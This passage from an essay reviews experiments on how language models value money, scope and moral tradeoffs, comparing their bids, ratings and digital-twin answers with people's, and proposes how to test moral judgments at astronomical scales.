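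Huang and colleagues tried three other changes:

- They gave the models $10,000 and let them play 100 times at a fixed price. About half offered $100 a game, the most they could afford.
- They told the models they had either $100 or $10,000. Only 5 of the 28 raised their bids moderately with wealth, as people tend to do, while 13 bid nearly everything they had.
- They assigned the models jobs with low, middling or high pay. In most models, bids did not rise steadily with income.

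Adding the words "Imagine you are a human" made some responses more humanlike but left 65 percent in the same category. Huang and colleagues cannot tell whether the original bids came from training examples, general caution or something else. They also inferred what counts as humanlike from earlier research instead of asking people the same questions.

One plausible explanation is that the models calculate an expected value when the result is a usable number, and otherwise name a price that looks sensible. If so, modest bids in the original game are weak evidence of how models would respond to the devil's tickets, because every ticket has a finite expected value. A model that bids cautiously when the expected value is infinite might accept all 50,000 swaps. Huang and colleagues turned off reasoning in most of the models, and a model with reasoning turned on might notice where the swaps were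 leading.

### One amount at a time

Carson reported that people almost always respond more to size when they see several sizes together. The same change of format has a large effect on models. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. The ratings show how models translate amounts into the language of feeling, but they are not evidence that the models feel anything.

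Marks and Vollberg described the ratings with a power curve, in which the strength of feeling grows as a power of the amount of money. An exponent of 1 means that feeling grows in proportion to money.

| How the ratings or choices were made | Exponent | Effect of ten times as much money |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models rating one amount at a time | 0.01 to 0.37 | 1.02 to 2.3 times the feeling |
| Two models rating all the amounts together | 0.87 to 0.98 | 7.4 to 9.5 times the feeling |
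| Standard estimate from people's choices | 0.88 | 7.6 times the value |

The models often gave even a small win nearly the highest possible score when they rated it alone. Their choices between a sure amount and a gamble showed a different pattern. Five of the nine models took the gamble in at least 94 percent of cases where its expected value was higher than the sure amount, and in at most 10 percent of cases where it was lower. The other four followed expected value less closely, and one of them, GPT-4o mini, took the gamble more than half the time even when its expected value was lower.

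A developer who used a model to rate outcomes one by one could therefore get ratings that barely depend on size, even though the same model's choices depended on size almost proportionally. However, the stakes never exceeded £12. People have good reason to value such small sums in proportion to their size, so the result does not show that models would value lives proportionally too.

A second experiment used larger stakes and an established test of scope. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six models a published survey about cleaning up rivers in the United States. The models advised a household on whether to vote for a cleanup plan with a set yearly cost for five years. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote in all 600 trials of the first round, even at $3,000 a year on an income of $75,000. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, responded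 sensibly to price and income. Both also valued cleaning the whole region at least as highly as cleaning only the household's own watershed within it, in every comparison that Alexander and Kling could score.

A model can pass that test while hardly responding to size. For the smallest improvement, Sonnet 5's advice implied paying about $1,155 a year for the local watershed and $1,463 for the whole region, only 1.27 times as much for an area about 25 times as large. The advice valued a distant watershed the size of the local one at $462. If the local watershed and 24 distant ones were valued separately, the total would be over $12,000 a year.

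A household earning $75,000 might refuse to pay that much no matter how strongly it cared, so its budget explains some of the difference. People were no more sensitive than the models. In the original survey, they valued the local watershed at $316 on average and the region at $300. Alexander and Kling stress that passing such tests shows that a model's answers are coherent, not that they are correct.

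### Simulated people

Researchers sometimes ask a model to answer as a particular person would, which directly tests whether it copies human inconsistency. One such inconsistency is the "less is more" effect, in which people rate a worse option above a better one when each person sees only one of them. For example, they may rate a safety measure that would save 98 percent of 150 people above one that would save all 150, although nobody who saw both descriptions would prefer to save fewer people. The first measure is rated higher because "98 percent" sounds close to perfect, while 150 alone gives people nothing to compare it with.

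In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans for over two hours each and built a "digital twin" of each by giving a model that person's answers. The survey's version of "less is more" tested whether an option seemed more attractive when it included a possible loss. Both the people and their twins, which ran on GPT-4.1 mini, showed the effect.

The twins did not copy all of the people's judgments. About 45 percent of the people refused a vaccine with a 5 percent risk of death that would protect them from a flu with a 10 percent risk, but only 4 percent of the twins did. In a guessing test, all the twins chose the best strategy, while only about 30 percent of the people did. In a pair of lottery questions, people's choices changed in a way that violates expected utility theory, whereas every twin chose the safer lottery both times.

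In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) used the same survey and built twins with six other models. Depending on the model, the twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 effects found in people. The three DeepSeek models did not show "less is more", although one of them, DeepSeek V4-Flash, reproduced the most effects overall. The twins' answers also varied less than people's and were closer to what textbooks recommend. Models may recognise famous puzzles and recall the approved answer. Most twins seem to have done this when they were given a misleading number and still correctly stated how many African countries belong to the United Nations.

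If the goal is to extrapolate people's actual answers, every human bias that a model lacks is a source of prediction error, but losing the "less is more" bias is an improvement if the goal is a ranking to act on. The process that removes this bias could also remove judgments that people would want to keep, such as Pummer's refusal to add up hangnail pains.

### Training a model to decide consistently

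Developers can also train models to be consistent. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) did this with six small models in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. They asked each model how likely an event was, such as a student dropping out, and then gave it the costs of acting and of not acting. If needless support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, the model should recommend support whenever its estimate of the chance of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9 percent.

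Before training, models answering without reasoning contradicted the probability they had just stated in a quarter to a half of their decisions. Yamin and colleagues then trained them on examples that paired each model's own probability with the action it implied, which reduced the contradictions for every model. The improvement carried over well to subjects outside the training, but less well to new ways of presenting costs. When training left out a whole type of presentation, such as bets and trades, models trained to answer directly still contradicted themselves on that type 16 to 43 percent of the time.

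They also trained models to notice when a necessary cost was missing and to withhold a decision. The best model identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in 99.7 percent of cases. Eckersley wants AI systems to do something similar when their objectives leave a comparison uncertain. But the missing costs in this experiment were facts that someone had removed from the description. When a model compares A with Z, the description is complete, but people have no agreed way to weigh one against the other.

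This training makes a model apply values consistently, but it doesn't determine which values. The researchers supplied every cost, and the largest was at most ten times the smallest. The same method would train a model to prefer Z if the costs came from the total view, or A if they came from a critical-level view.

Mazeika and colleagues also changed a model's values by retraining it to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced its political bias, including in situations outside the training data. Even a real assembly's votes could form a cycle, so the developer would still need a rule for repairing cycles before training began.

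### Copied, smoothed over or replaced

Language models sometimes copy human inconsistency, sometimes smooth it over, and sometimes replace it with different behavior. Which one appears depends partly on how people question the models or combine their answers. "Less is more" among Toubia's twins and the flat ratings of single amounts seem to copy human inconsistency. In Wasson's averages, the researchers' own method smoothed over the inconsistency and produced stable moral rankings. In the shortened St Petersburg game, the models seem instead to replace human behavior, since they bid the expected value and people given a similar game behave differently.

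There is also evidence of replacement in moral judgments. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) compared models with the public on two parts of utilitarian thinking: willingness to harm one person to benefit others, and equal concern for everyone. Models strongly rejected such harm but strongly endorsed equal concern, a combination that is not typical of ordinary people or the main moral theories. A model with those views might agree with Huemer that distant strangers count fully, but refuse to harm anyone for their sake.

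*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) compared 22 models with 132 people to test whether agreement on a basic dilemma continues when its details change. In some dilemmas, a person could break a rule to help a stranger, and the researchers replaced the stranger with a relative. Other changes stressed the good consequences of breaking the rule or described the victim's suffering vividly. All three changes made both people and models more likely to favor breaking the rule, but most models responded most strongly to consequences, while people responded most strongly to relationships and then to emotion. Models that agreed well with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift their judgments in the same way.

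The pattern Alexander described with his train map appears here after one small change to an everyday dilemma. The human sample was small and covered only 20 scenarios, so the exact figures may not hold. Even so, agreement on familiar cases is poor evidence that a model will share people's judgments about A and Z.

### What a test at astronomical scales would need

No published experiment seems to have tested models' moral judgments across astronomical numbers of people. The river survey comes closest to a direct test of scope, but its largest area was only about 25 times its smallest. Results like these cannot safely be extended to trillions. On Mazeika's logarithmic curves, for example, if one good's value rises 10 percent more steeply than another's, the exchange rate between them changes by a factor of about 13 between ten units and a trillion.

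A direct test would give a model the same choice at many sizes, from ten people to 10^15 or more, and write the numbers in several ways to check that the model had read them correctly. It would include each step in a chain of comparisons as well as a direct comparison of the first and last options. For populations, the model would compare A with A+, A+ with Z, and A with Z, then choose among all three. For tiny probabilities, it would consider the devil's swaps one by one and also choose between the first ticket and the last.

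The earlier experiments suggest several precautions. Researchers should reverse the order of the options and report the results for each order before averaging them. They should allow answers such as "equally good" and "impossible to compare", and test models both with and without reasoning. They should also give the cases new names, numbers and settings, because the training data probably includes discussions of the repugnant conclusion and a model could repeat a philosopher's answer. In some trials the model should act, such as by allocating a budget in a simulation, since its stated preferences may not guide its behaviour.

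Telling copying from replacement would require people to answer the same questions as the model. Suppose their answers matched the invented example, with 90 percent preferring A+ to A, 70 percent Z to A+, and 80 percent A to Z. A model that copied these judgments would make the same choices at about the same rates. A model that smoothed them as the reward model did would choose A+ over A about 60 percent of the time, Z over A+ about 40 percent, and A over Z about 50 percent. A model that replaced them with the total view would nearly always choose A+ over A and Z over A+, and almost never A over Z.

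To find out where a model's answers came from, researchers would also have to test it before and after training on human feedback, and compare both versions with the raters' own answers. A cycle already present before the feedback training would have come from the text the model was first trained on, while one that appeared only afterwards would more likely have come from the raters or the reward model.
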